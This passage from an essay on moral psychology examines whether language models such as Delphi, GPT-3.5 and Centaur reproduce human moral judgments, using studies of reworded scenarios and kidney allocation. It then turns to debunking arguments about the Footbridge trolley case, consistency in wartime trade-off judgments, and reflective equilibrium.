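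Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi makes moral judgments, although its makers call it a descriptive model. When it answers "it's wrong", it is judging the act rather than reporting what a population thinks, as a survey would, and repeating the common view to its users reinforces that view. They contrast Delphi's reliance on common opinion with a famous contest in which the average of people's guesses at an ox's weight was almost exactly right. Those guesses could be checked against the ox's actual weight, whereas a majority's moral view may be a prejudice, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies correct such views through debate, but nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it accountable.

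Jiang and colleagues maintain that they aim to predict the judgments of American participants, without endorsing them. In the revised account, they trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments about many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. They say that such patterns can't show what is right without further argument. They accept that a crowd can share a prejudice, and propose to correct for this with explicit principles. They say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

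This is a good reply to the charge of confusing descriptive and normative questions, but a weaker reply to the worry about how the model is used. The revised account uses Delphi to pick the more morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. Its human rights test counts every rejection as an error, whatever the crowdworkers believed. Both uses need a standard of what is right, which a prediction of people's opinions cannot provide.

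Part of the trouble is that a single verdict hides disagreement. If 60% of people would call an act rude and 40% would call it fine, training pushes the network towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the user sees only "it's rude". Showing the percentages would preserve the disagreement and make the output a forecast of opinion again. Talat and colleagues would still object that the forecast covers only the population that supplied the data, at the time it was collected.

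### A correlation of 0.95

General-purpose language models soon did well without special moral training. In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, tested GPT-3.5 on 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from a car. After seeing 16 examples with human ratings, the model rated each act from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. The team compared men and women and different age groups on one set of scenarios, and the correlation was above 0.93 for each group.

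GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, but its score still illustrates how to interpret such correlations. A high correlation is easy to get when the scenarios range from very bad to very good. Suppose half of the acts are plainly bad, with an average rating of −3, and half are plainly good, with an average of 3. Within each half, the human and model ratings both have a standard deviation of 0.7 but are uncorrelated. Over the whole set, the covariance is 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 and each variance is 9 + 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 9.49, so the correlation is 9/9.49, or about 0.95. Such a model can distinguish a rescue from an assault, but it can't predict better than chance which of two assaults people think is worse. Most theories in moral psychology differ over comparisons between such similar acts.

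Dillion and colleagues were cautious about their result, calling it an anecdote and listing cases where the model went wrong. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In both cases, two moral considerations conflict. The researchers also noted that a language model tends to reduce the range of human opinion to the most common view, so it can stand in for only one participant.

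The test items may also have been in the training text. The scenarios came from published papers, and a model trained on a paper could reproduce its ratings without judging anything. Suppose a model's ratings would correlate with people's at 0.6 on new scenarios, but it has memorised the human ratings for half of the test. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the overall correlation rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Dillion and colleagues checked for memorised scenarios and concluded that these did not explain their result. Such checks are less good at detecting help from training text that discusses very similar acts in very similar words.

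### Thirty reworded scenarios

To test for that, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They collected ratings from four language models and from 374 Americans, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded set.

| Act | Original: people | Original: GPT-4o mini | Change | Reworded: people | Reworded: GPT-4o mini |
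|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 | neighbour → mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 | shame → shave | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 | stray cats → rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | wrongfully → rightfully | −1.35 | 3.81 |

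Rewording moved the human ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama that researchers trained further on psychology experiments. All four models are now outdated.

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Model's original ratings against its new ones |
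|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

People's ratings of the two versions correlated at only 0.54, because they noticed that the acts were different. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

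Judging by the published ratings, the original test also seems to have been too easy. None of the 30 original acts had an average human rating between −1.9 and 2.3, so a program that answered 3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would have correlated with people at 0.99, as well as the best language models did. The rewording brought the ratings much closer together (their standard deviation fell from 2.9 to 1.3), and correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation to predict. Part of the drop from 0.99 to about 0.6 therefore comes from asking harder questions, although this does not explain the mosquito result.

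The human ratings of the new items are also an imperfect standard. One item was reworded from helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection to helping him *into* it, and people still gave it an average rating of 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale. Some of them presumably read what they expected to read, as the models seem to have done more often.

Newer models may well get the mosquito item right, but repeating the test on them would require new items, since these 30 and their ratings are now public too. Schröder and colleagues want researchers to check a model against people for every new application. They cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that this defeats the purpose of using a model, because anyone who has to collect the human answers might as well use them. That seems too strong, because a researcher with 5,000 scenarios could collect human answers to a random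 200 and use them to estimate how far to trust the model on the rest, though not on a different kind of scenario.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Choices between kidney patients avoid some of these problems, because the researcher can vary the patients' features one at a time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier studies. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since superseded all of these. Penn State University, which led the work, reports that the team presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026 (Fetzer, 2026).

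When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly matched the human majority in choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched it less well on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, and several models that favoured more dependents in simple pairs no longer matched people's choices when age and drinking also varied.

People and models differed most clearly when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. In one task, 289 people and 30 runs of each model compared eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age before drinking, but might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank frequently and was in remission. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker,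 whatever the patients' ages and health. A weighted sum of the features can produce a rule in which one feature always decides only if that feature's weight is larger than all the others combined.

Dickerson and colleagues also used the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study of stability. The models matched people on the easy pairs and often took the minority side on the hard ones. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list. But people were almost evenly divided on one of the hard pairs, so a model that takes the minority side there still agrees with nearly half of the population.

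The models also rarely varied their answers. Over 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for that pair. When the researchers gave each model the same pairs 60 times, only 0.2 to 6% of its answers went against its own usual choice. The gap is smaller if we compare a model with one person instead of a crowd. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, individuals departed from their own usual answers about 7% of the time, so a model resembles one unusually steady participant, as Dillion and colleagues had suggested. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison with a crowd is the relevant one for a hospital that would consult a single model repeatedly, since its patients would always face the same view.

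The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded that option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". People chose it far more often. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggested to Fetzer that people may do so to avoid responsibility for the choice. If so, many of the human coin flips did not express uncertainty about the right answer, and the models' decisiveness does not show that they fail to detect such uncertainty.

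Further training on human choices helped. The team trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on each person's next ten choices. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data scored 78%, so a model's language ability seems to add nothing once someone has described each patient with three numbers. The trained models did learn to flip coins, but usually at the wrong times. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

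### Training a model to be helpful

Chatbots may differ from people partly because of the training that makes them chatbots. Developers first train a "base" model to predict human-written text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason correctly and give answers that users like, a stage called *post-training*.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures the effect of post-training with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments in which 208,021 people gave 25.9 million responses. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* summarises the results for three families of models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. In nearly every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than the assistant built from it. Qwen's base models improved with each generation, but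 the gap between them and their assistants widened. Telling a model a participant's age, sex, nationality and education made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses.

These results cover psychology experiments in general, and the damage varied widely between kinds of task and was smallest in economic games. But there is a plausible reason to expect damage in moral cases too. An assistant learns to give answers that users and developers approve of, and people often don't behave in the ways they approve of.

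Results from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* fit this explanation. Six models, among them GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about someone who witnesses a crime. They nearly always said that reporting it is right, even if the offender was the witness's parent or child. They said much less often that people do report it, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. When asked "Do you report it?", they answered almost as they had about what is right. The models thus produced the human pattern of loyalty only when asked about other people, so a researcher who wants a substitute participant should ask the model to predict what people would say rather than ask for its own answer.

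A model that agrees with people about a case may still change its answer for different reasons. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models but the smallest effect (8 points) on 132 people surveyed about 20 of the dilemmas. Involving family had the largest effect on people (12 points).

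GPT-4o mini agreed with people on about 65% of the unchanged dilemmas, and a small open model called OpenHermes on only about 35%. Yet for two of the three changes to the dilemmas, OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's than GPT-4o mini's did. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreeing with people's judgments and shifting as people do are largely separate. But with 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 3 of the 18 they report for the best model from each developer reach it. The evidence that people and models differ, on average, in which changes shift their judgments is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of individual models.

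Models can also respond to morally irrelevant features of a question. Sauter and Schirmer cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found that language models amplify cognitive biases. Suppose a model leans towards answering "no". It might say no both when asked whether the man in Switch may flip the switch and when asked whether he may leave it alone. Either answer by itself would look like a moral position, so the bias could distort a comparison with people. To average out such effects, Sauter and Schirmer put each dilemma to each model 60 times, in three wordings and with the two options in both orders.

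### Centaur and the dispute over its fit

If training for helpfulness makes models less like people, training on human behaviour might have the opposite effect. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Centaur* by training Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The training is the same as Delphi's, except that the network predicts a participant's next choice from everything that happened earlier in the session. Centaur predicted choices better than every specialised model psychologists had built for the individual tasks. According to The Decoder, the 2026 study found that Centaur also did better than its competitors on new tasks.

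Binz and colleagues called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that it models behaviour, not cognition. He adds that Binz and colleagues had toned down their claims by the time their paper appeared in a journal. Schröder and colleagues summarise a similar critique by Bowers and colleagues: nobody had given Centaur difficult tests, it is unclear how to derive a psychological theory from it, and it is free of the limits on human thinking. A person asked to remember a long list, for instance, will forget most of it, whereas a language model can consult the whole list as long as it is in the prompt.

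One disputed result comes from the two-step task, which separates the model-free and model-based learning on which Cushman based his theory of Footbridge. A participant makes a first choice that usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and may find a reward there. If a reward follows an unusual move, a model-free learner repeats the first choice because a reward came after it. A model-based learner switches to the other option because it usually leads to the place where the reward was. Human participants range from one strategy to the other. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's simulated participants show a similar range, with clusters at both ends as in the human data.

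This is more impressive than matching the average, which a model could do with a single strategy that no person uses. But it doesn't show that Centaur learns in either way. A network trained on thousands of transcripts of the task could continue one in the style of a model-free learner without storing a value for each action, just as the linear kidney model predicted most choices of simulated deciders who followed other rules. As *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out, the task also has no correct answers for scoring either people or the model. Centaur's predictions of human choices have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.51. That is equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing if there are two options.

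In Marr's terms, Centaur's fit is evidence of which responses people give in which situations, but little evidence of how they arrive at them. On tasks with too few participants to train a separate neural network, Centaur could still be useful in place of the network in Agrawal and colleagues' method for finding a readable model's avoidable errors. It would first have to predict held-out answers to the task better than the readable model does. Its record on moral ratings is discouraging, since on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios it did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

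### Letting a language model read and another model judge

The kidney results suggest dividing the work between a language model and a readable cognitive model. Once someone has coded the features of a case, a decision tree predicts choices as well as a language model does, but it cannot extract those features from a story. Language models handle stories well, but nobody can inspect how they reach a verdict, so in a mixed design the language model only fills in the table of features, and the cognitive model calculates the judgment.

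For the trolley cases, a researcher might ask the language model two questions about each story: does the rescue depend on the victim's body (*M* = 1 if so, 0 if not), and does the agent use personal force (*F* = 1 or 0)? The 42-country averages then fit the formula

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.45 − 0.51*M* − 0.90*F*)))

which gives 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. With three parameters the fit is guaranteed, but the formula now makes predictions about any story the language model can code. If the agent drops the victim through a trapdoor, *M* is 1 and *F* is 0, and the formula predicts 72%. That is in the right direction, but people rate the trapdoor only somewhat better than the push, so 21 points may be too many.

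The advantage of this design is that researchers can trace errors to their source. If the prediction for a new story is wrong, they can check how the language model coded the story. If the model missed a shove, for example, the coding was at fault. If the codes are right, the formula is wrong or a feature is missing. Human coders can check a sample of the answers quickly, because "did he touch the victim?" has a correct answer in a way that "was it wrong?" may not.

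The language model's moral verdict may distort its codes. Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad, and a network trained on what people write may well do the same. If it codes a death as "intended" because the act sounds wicked, the readable model only reproduces a judgment that the network has already made. To test for this, the researcher could write pairs of stories with the same causal structure, in which the side effect is a death in one and a pleasant surprise in the other. The codes for means and side effects should not differ within a pair. Schröder and colleagues' rewordings provide the opposite test, because the codes should change when a mosquito replaces a neighbour.

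Jiang and colleagues built DelphiHYBRID, which combines the judgments of a neural network, Delphi, with written moral rules. The system takes a description such as "mass genocide for greater good", rephrases it in several ways and splits it into parts ("mass genocide", "achieve a greater good"). Delphi judges each version and each part. The system derives further judgments from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then links judgments that logically conflict and searches for the most consistent set. For example, if two judgments of the same act are negative and one is neutral, dropping the neutral one removes every conflict, while keeping it would mean dropping the other two. Delphi alone classed the genocide example as neutral, but the combined system classed it as negative.

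The rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally extreme questions that users had asked Delphi, but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. A user can see which rule or which part of the description led to a verdict, and can change a rule they disagree with. But many of the judgments the program weighs still come from Delphi, and nobody can trace those further. The rules also come from a philosopher's theory of what morality requires, so they make the system more defensible on genocide but don't make it a better account of how people reach the same verdict.

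## From the causes of an intuition to its reliability

A good account of how people reach a verdict can also give a reason to doubt the verdict. If a model predicts jury decisions better once it includes the defendant's race, for example, most people will trust those decisions less. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. A judgment depends on feature *F* of a case.
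2. *F* is morally irrelevant.
3. So the judgment deserves less weight as evidence of what is right.

A model can support step 1, but step 2 is a normative claim.

### Physical force in Footbridge

The best-known debunking argument concerns the push in Footbridge. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) reprints a 2009 experiment in which Greene and his colleagues varied how the man falls from the bridge. They were interested in "personal force", which an agent uses when his own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Pushing someone with a pole counts, but opening a trapdoor doesn't, because gravity moves the victim. Each participant judged one version. The percentages in the table come from *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), a work in progress.

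| Method | Touches the man | Personal force | Agent nearby | Called it acceptable | Average on nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push by hand | yes | yes | yes | 31% | 3.89 |
| Push with a pole | no | yes | yes | 33% | 4.15 |
| Trapdoor, switch beside the man | no | no | yes | 59% | 5.14 |
| Trapdoor, switch elsewhere | no | no | no | 63% | 5.02 |

Neither touching the man nor distance made a significant difference. Replacing the pole with a trapdoor nearly doubled acceptance but moved the average rating by only one point. Some participants may have doubted that a push would stop a trolley, so the team also asked participants what they thought would happen in real life. The effect of force remained after the team adjusted for their answers.

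The philosopher Peter Singer had already drawn a normative conclusion from earlier brain-imaging work by Greene's group. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method people could have used a million years ago or by a more recent one, so we should ignore our reaction against the push. He also challenges the practice of attacking a moral theory by showing that it conflicts with common intuitions. Philosophers often use Footbridge this way against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. If the intuition is a leftover from our evolutionary past, as Singer suspects, the conflict may not count against the theory.

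In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues for a similar conclusion, both with the three-step argument and by comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Like automatic settings, emotional reactions work well for the kinds of problem that shaped them. Deliberate reasoning is the manual mode, and Greene thinks people should rely on it more when they face an unfamiliar problem. He concludes that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism over deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome.

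### Berker's objection

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, criticises Singer's argument and an earlier version of Greene's. He first rejects the argument that the reaction against the push is unreliable because it is emotional. Psychologists can call a mental shortcut unreliable in, say, probability problems because they know the right answers, whereas people disagree about the right answers in ethics.

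The argument therefore has to rely on the claim that force is irrelevant. But Berker says that people can judge that claim only by using their moral intuitions, and that once they accept it, the brain scans add nothing. The argument would be just as good if the reaction against the push were unemotional, or if it came from the same part of the brain as the approval of the switch. A defender of deontology can also use the same strategy against consequentialist judgments. They can say that these judgments overlook relevant features, such as the separateness of the people who gain and lose, and the two sides are then back to arguing about which features matter.

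Berker does allow neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain region that distinguishes intended from unintended acts in other settings is also active during a moral judgment, that is a clue that the judgment depends on the same distinction. Researchers still have to decide whether the distinction matters morally.

Greene replies that an argument can depend on a normative premise and still need science. He uses the example of juries in death penalty cases. To show that these juries are unfair, we need evidence that race affects their verdicts as well as the principle that it shouldn't. Similarly, we can't conclude anything about our trolley judgments from the principle that muscular force is irrelevant until an experiment shows that they depend on it. He adds that nearly everyone accepts this principle, whatever moral theory they prefer, so he isn't assuming consequentialism in order to prove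 it.

This reply counts against the claim that the science plays no part in the argument, but it concedes much of Berker's case. Greene agrees that brain data are not essential, and that they matter because they support a psychological theory that other evidence could also support. The bridge experiment, for example, used no brain scans. Berker agrees that killing with bare hands is not in itself worse than killing from a distance. But he doubts that so crude a distinction explains the judgments, and points out that the 2009 experiment did not test cases in which the agent forces the man off the bridge with a knife or tricks him into stepping backwards. If people disapproved of those acts as much as the push, muscular force would not be the whole explanation.

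### When people don't know what moves them

If everyone who rejected the push said "because he would have to use his muscles", philosophers could debate that reason without an experiment. An experiment becomes necessary when people can't report the feature that influences their judgment, or would sincerely deny that it does.

Framing effects are the clearest case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Participants preferred the certain option by three to one. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, the preference almost exactly reversed. Each person saw only one description, so the effect appears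 only when the groups are compared, and no participant could have noticed it by examining their own reasons. Step 2 is also about as hard to dispute as a moral premise can be, because the two descriptions refer to the same outcomes.

Other cases are less clear. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe research on whether people can be responsible for their actions if earlier causes determine everything they do. Participants tended to say yes after reading about a particular person's behaviour and no after reading an abstract description. Showing that the concrete story affects their judgment doesn't settle whether it distorts that judgment or helps them see what responsibility involves.

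### Which answer to correct

Even if both premises are true, they support less than Greene and Singer want. If force is irrelevant, the push and the trapdoor should get the same verdict, but it doesn't follow that both are acceptable. People may be too harsh on the push or too lenient about the trapdoor.

The formula fitted to the 42-country averages in the previous section includes a term for personal force. Removing that term raises predicted acceptance in Footbridge from 51% to 72%, the same as in Loop. We could instead judge every case as though it involved a shove, in which case Footbridge stays at 51%, Loop falls to 51% and Switch falls from 81% to 63%. Both corrections treat force as irrelevant. The data give no reason to choose one over the other, though a consequentialist would prefer the first and someone who thinks people approve of killing too easily would prefer the second.

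Greene argues that the fault must lie with the intuitive reaction, since consequentialist reasoning depends only on the number of deaths, which is the same in all four versions. But a strict ban on killing people as a means also gives the same verdict in all four, so ignoring force is not an advantage unique to counting lives. Greene acknowledges that deontological thinking might be generally right and that our intuitions might just apply it imperfectly.

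To show that the intuitive side deserves less trust, he relies on his theory that automatic processes produce deontological judgments and deliberate reasoning produces consequentialist ones. Among other evidence, he reports that people gave more consequentialist answers after trick maths problems that taught them to distrust their first response. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) points out that the theory makes two claims, and that evidence for one need not support the other. Both those who reject the push and those who accept it might do so automatically. And even if reasoning does produce the consequentialist answer, it has to start from some view about what matters.

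The camera comparison is meant to fill this gap by giving a reason to distrust automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems, whatever the right moral theory is. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises the notion of unfamiliarity it relies on. One difficulty is that Footbridge can be described as either unfamiliar or familiar. Nobody has experience of stopping a trolley with a human body, but shoving someone to his death is a very old kind of violence, so whether the automatic setting suits the case depends on which description we choose.

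The experiment also leaves much of the resistance to killing the man unexplained. When the agent dropped him through a trapdoor from elsewhere, 37% still found it unacceptable, compared with 69% when the agent pushed him by hand. Force can account for the 32-point difference but not for the remaining 37%. Some of these people probably object to using the man as a means. Greene suspects that the distinction between means and side effects may also reflect the limits of our minds more than a moral truth. Berker's objection is much stronger here, because many philosophers defend this distinction, whereas hardly anyone defends muscular force as a moral principle. A debunker who calls the distinction irrelevant therefore assumes what the other side denies.

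The two features also interact. In another part of the 2009 study, a man stood on a narrow bridge that the agent had to cross to reach a switch. Participants judged knocking him off as a side effect of running across about as acceptable as throwing the switch in Loop, but they rated deliberately pushing him aside about a point lower on average. So people seem to respond to force mainly when the agent uses it on the victim on purpose. Berker had warned that the feature behind these judgments might look more relevant once accurately described, and "deliberately shoving someone to his death" does sound more relevant than "using one's muscles". Greene can answer that opening the trapdoor is just as deliberate, so only force is left to explain why people judge the two acts differently.

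Greene acknowledges that force and intention don't explain all the results. Participants rated Loop as more acceptable than the distant trapdoor, although in both cases the agent uses the victim as a means and applies no personal force. Nobody can say whether the factor behind this difference is morally relevant until researchers identify it.

### The war dilemma

A model can also give us reason to trust an intuition. Greene describes the happier possibility that our judgments depend on features that, on reflection, ought to influence them. A first step towards showing this is to find a coherent principle behind judgments that seem inconsistent.

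In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) looked for such a system in people's judgments about a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B. It can fight only B's army, or it can also bomb civilians to make B surrender sooner. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb at all. Killing 4 million civilians would end the war immediately and save almost all the soldiers. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. Participants chose the option that felt morally right, and unlike in the trolley cases, they could choose a compromise.

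The 1,745 participants, all American adults, judged 21 versions with different numbers of soldiers at risk and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved per civilian killed. They judged each version twice, once when the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, and once when either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers. Altogether, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once.

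Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's choices were consistent by a standard from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The idea is that choosing one option over another reveals a preference, and a person's revealed preferences should not contradict each other. Suppose someone makes these two choices, with all numbers in millions:

| | Soldiers at risk | Civilians at risk | Chosen | Also available |
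|---|---|---|---|---|
| War 1 | 6 | 3 | Spare 2 civilians, save 2 soldiers | Spare 0 civilians, save 6 soldiers |
| War 2 | 5 | 4 | Spare 0 civilians, save 5 soldiers | Spare 2 civilians, save 2.5 soldiers |

In War 1 she prefers (2, 2) to (0, 6), so she must also prefer (2, 2) to (0, 5), which saves fewer soldiers than (0, 6) and no more civilians. In War 2 she chooses (0, 5) over (2, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2). She therefore ranks (2, 2) both above and below (0, 5). If saving more people is always better, no single way of valuing the two groups' lives can justify both choices.

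A person can commit up to 152 such violations over 21 versions. Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with several kinds of simulated participant. The table shows the results for unwilling civilians and conscripted soldiers.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random choices | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
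| Simulated: each choice copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme choices, with compromises only as slips | 39% | 62% | 3 |

The simulated participants in the fourth row respond to the numbers just as the real ones do on average, but they are far less consistent. People evidently brought a fairly stable set of priorities to all 21 versions. Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a "rightness function" to the average answers. It is roughly

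rightness = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*)

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* the number of soldiers saved and α the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the version with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, the highest rightness comes from sparing about 2.0, 1.6 and 2.9 million civilians respectively. So the judgments shifted with consent, and in the direction one would expect if people think volunteers have accepted some of the risk.

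These results challenge an earlier suggestion by Greene and Cushman that the reaction against killing works like an alarm, in that people can't weigh it against other values. Greene responded that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that the theory still has no mechanism that would make compromises consistent with each other.

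Guzmán and colleagues go further and argue that neither an inflexible rule nor conscious reasoning could produce consistent compromises, since a person would have to keep track of as many as 435 comparisons. This claim is too strong. A person could follow the rule "always kill half as many civilians as it would take to end the war immediately", which spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. This option maximizes *c* × *s*, so her choices would be consistent (apart from rounding, as the survey offered only whole millions), and she wouldn't have to remember anything. The rule can't explain the average answers, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some individuals may have used it, and the consistency test would not detect this.

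### Consistent and wrong

Consistency does little to vindicate a person's judgments. If two of them contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, but consistent judgments can all be mistaken. A person who always bombs as much as possible and a person who never bombs both pass the test perfectly, even though they disagree about all 21 wars. Someone who gave no weight to civilians of a particular religion could also pass.

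Intuitions can be consistent and still open to debunking. Someone who treats a shove as being as bad as five extra deaths would refuse to push one man to save five, since one death plus the shove counts as six, but she would use the trapdoor, and she would push to save seven. A simple principle explains all her judgments, but it gives great weight to a feature that almost nobody thinks is morally important. A defender of her intuitions would have to show that the principle is plausible as well as coherent.

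### Competence and performance

People's judgments rarely fit a principle perfectly, so anyone who proposes one has to explain the exceptions. Linguists distinguish *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how she uses that knowledge when she is tired, distracted or short of memory. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most people can't understand it at first. A linguist can reasonably attribute the difficulty to limited memory instead of changing the grammar. Moral psychologists who borrow the distinction can likewise say that a person has a principle but sometimes fails to apply it.

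This is legitimate if there is independent evidence of the failure. Guzmán and colleagues worked out what slips would look like before appealing to them. If people always meant to choose an extreme and occasionally clicked on the wrong option, those who compromised should mostly have done so once or twice. In fact, 85% of them did so at least three times, and the average was 8.8. The simulation with one slip per person applies the same check to their own theory, because it shows how many violations a single mistake would typically cause.

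Without such checks, a theorist could dismiss even the failure of Mikhail's rules on Loop as a mistake by the people surveyed. The rules forbid throwing the switch, but 72% of people in the 42-country survey would throw it. The noise ceilings calculated earlier for repeated dilemmas imply that people slip at most about 11% of the time, so if everyone's competence forbade the act, no more than about 11% should accept it by mistake. If most people depart from the rule, and in the same direction in every country, that is much better evidence against the rule than for widespread carelessness.

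The distinction also matters for the argument about force. A debunker thinks the effect of the push helps produce deontological judgments. A deontologist can reply that people have a sound principle against using others but fail to apply it in the trapdoor case because there is no shove. The percentages fit both accounts. Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people about both cases, in random order, and then pointing out any difference in their answers. If people withdrew their approval of the trapdoor, that would support the deontologist's account of the error. If they came to accept the push, that would support Greene's. Some might keep both answers and would then have to explain why force matters.

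## Simulating the adjustment of judgments and principles

Someone who learns that she accepts the trapdoor but rejects the push can change either verdict or look for a principle that justifies treating the cases differently. If she keeps revising until her judgments about cases and her general principles fit each other, she has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference in logic. John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics.

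The Delphi team took up Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in people's judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes how people revise their principles and judgments in light of each other. They may have to give up a principle that conflicts with a firm judgment, or a judgment that conflicts with an otherwise convincing principle.

### Which judgments count

Rawls admits only "considered" judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making such a judgment is confident and reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. The starting points can be judgments about single cases, such as "he must not push", or general principles, such as "always save the greater number".

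Counting only confident judgments is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who is also hesitantly drawn to equality. Discarding his hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to change his mind.

A person reaches a narrow equilibrium if she only looks for principles that match her initial judgments and makes minor corrections. Rawls favoured a wide equilibrium, which also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. He doubted that anyone could ever finish doing this.

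### A score for the fit

These descriptions leave open when a person should change the principle and when they should change the judgment. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) provides rules that a computer can follow.

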